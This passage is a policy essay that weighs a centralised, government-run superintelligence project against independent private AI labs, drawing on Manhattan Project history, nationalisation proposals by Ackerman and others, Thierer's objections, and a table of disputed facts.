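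They are also too optimistic about inspections. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI because it would be separate from the rest of the economy. But in 2026 the labs that say they are trying to build superintelligence also sell chatbots and coding tools, often from the same data centres. An inspector would therefore need to know both where the chips were and what they were computing.

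The argument also applies only to a race for decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman say it does not cover a government that just wants better cyber defences or a modest lead. Avoiding a government programme would not end the race between private labs, which already worries some people in Beijing and Washington. But a public programme to dominate the world with superintelligence would make US intentions much clearer to China.

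### Would one project be more careful?

Another argument for a central programme has nothing to do with beating China:

1. Labs rush to release models partly because they are afraid that competitors will overtake them.
2. A single national project would have no competitors at home.
3. It could therefore stop to run tests at the most dangerous points.

This is one of the better arguments for centralisation, provided that the government also stops everyone else in the country from training frontier models. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board of experts could enforce such a pause, whereas a single lab that stopped training today would mainly lose customers to its competitors.

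But a national project would still have foreign competitors. In their 2024 essay *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought thought a merger would end the race between Western labs but might intensify the one with China, and they were unsure which effect would be larger. The Harrises want to know how well control methods work before deciding what the project should build, but they say this has to be balanced with "an imperative for speed". If even people this worried about the danger want to hurry, generals and politicians probably will too.

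The Manhattan Project is not an encouraging precedent. The United States started it because it feared a German bomb, but the work didn't slow down when Germany surrendered in May 1945. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 after he learned that Germany had given up on a bomb. He is usually described as the only scientist to quit for that reason.

Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to notice mistakes. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he could say publicly that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His former colleague Evan Hubinger then wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. An employee of a classified programme who published details to support such a warning could go to prison. Employees could complain to an inspector general or a congressional committee, but outside experts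 might never be able to check the evidence. In July 1945 about 70 Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition urging President Truman to limit his use of the bomb, but it never reached him.

Private labs are secretive too, and the Harrises' sources say some have ignored or silenced their own staff. But customers and independent researchers can test a product once it is on sale. A national project could make up for some of the lost outside testing by giving outside experts security clearances and letting them publish at least their conclusions. This would have to be planned from the start, because officials in a hurry would have little reason to add it later.

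### Who should have the power?

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who has spent years criticising the American security state, wants the government to seize the AI companies. His argument in Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, runs roughly as follows:

1. AI is a weapon of mass destruction, and the people who build it say it could kill everyone.
2. A handful of untrustworthy billionaires control it.
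3. Only the state is powerful enough to take it away from them.
4. The public should therefore own it.

Many readers took this as a call for a bailout. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he replied that the owners should get nothing and proposed using the Defense Production Act to take the companies.

His evidence against the companies is uneven. He says Anthropic would permit an AI model to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people, because it has drafted a bill that would let regulators block a model above that threshold. But a bill that lets regulators block a model above a threshold doesn't permit harm below it, and other laws would still apply. His stronger point is that the public can't see inside the labs and has no way to judge their warnings.

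The plan's legal basis is doubtful, as Ackerman partly admitted in an earlier Forever Wars essay, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry, and the next year Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse. Ackerman raised the possibility of adding judges to the Supreme Court. He also suggested waiting for the AI bubble to burst, then paying the companies barely enough for their services or putting them into receivership, but Anthropic, at least, was a long way from needing a rescue in 2026. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, so seizing the companies without payment would probably fail in court.

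Ackerman hopes that a stronger American left will take over the companies. The best reply is that any president could use the same powers. If the government had owned Anthropic in February 2026, Hegseth could have removed the company's two contract limits himself.

Some people on the left have noticed this problem. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that elites could keep control of AI under public ownership. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes nationalising the companies once investors abandon them, then aligning their models with democratic values. Buying shares instead would tie the public interest to the companies' profits, which could make the government reluctant to restrain them, as Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) points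 out.

Adam Thierer makes the opposite case in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that if the government owns AI companies, officials have to decide which firms and products succeed, and will tend to favour their friends. Because people increasingly use AI to find information and write, he also thinks politicians who controlled it could influence what people read and say. He applies this to "soft" nationalisation, such as public shareholdings, as well as to full ownership.

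Some of his examples are persuasive. The Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licences because he disliked their reporting. In the 1970s the economist Alfred Kahn took over the board that regulated airline routes and fares, found that it mainly protected the airlines, and helped abolish it.

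But these cases involve waste, favouritism and censorship. Thierer says little about the risk that developers might be unable to control the technology, which is the main reason many people want the government involved. The taxes and general regulations he prefers could cover some of the risk, but he doesn't explain which rules would stop a company from releasing a catastrophic model. He also describes AI as a market open to thousands of entrepreneurs, although only a few companies can afford to train the largest models.

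Surprisingly, Ackerman and Thierer both worry about AI companies and the government becoming too close. Ackerman dislikes AI companies embedding themselves in the security state, and R Street Institute quotes David Sacks's warning that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives some support to Thierer's side. The government put severe pressure on the company without owning any of it, but because Anthropic was private, it could refuse, sue and win one of its two cases.

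A national programme would need unusually strong checks. The Harrises propose something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. This is an odd model, since an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, as Gibbons points out. Davidson and Hadshar thought several projects would probably be better than one, mainly because a single project would put so much power in a few people's hands. Several labs can expose each other's mistakes and offer the public an alternative, though they can also push each other to take risks.

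### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much to trust elected officials compared with chief executives, but much of it is about facts.

| Question | What is known in late 2026 | What a "yes" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Would the first superintelligence give a decisive military lead? | Experts disagree, and nobody can test it yet | A stronger motive to race, and for rivals to attack |
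| Does China run a central AGI programme? | There is little public evidence of one | A stronger case for an American programme |
| Could a state protect model weights much better than a well-supported company? | Labs have been insecure; so was the Manhattan Project | A stronger case for moving the work to state sites |
| Can inspectors tell what a data centre is training? | They can find large sites, but chips can serve several purposes | A stronger case for an agreement with China |
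| Would a single project really stop when a test went badly? | There is no precedent in AI, and the bomb project kept going | A stronger case for one careful project |
| Could courts and Congress restrain the people running it? | Courts split over Anthropic; Congress barely knew about the bomb | Less danger from putting the government in charge |

The likelihood of losing control of superintelligence affects almost every row of the table and is probably the hardest thing to measure. If it is high, a race is reckless whether companies or governments run it, and a single project is attractive only if it would actually stop development. If it is low, the main danger comes from the people who control the system, which is a reason to keep several labs independent of each other and of the president.
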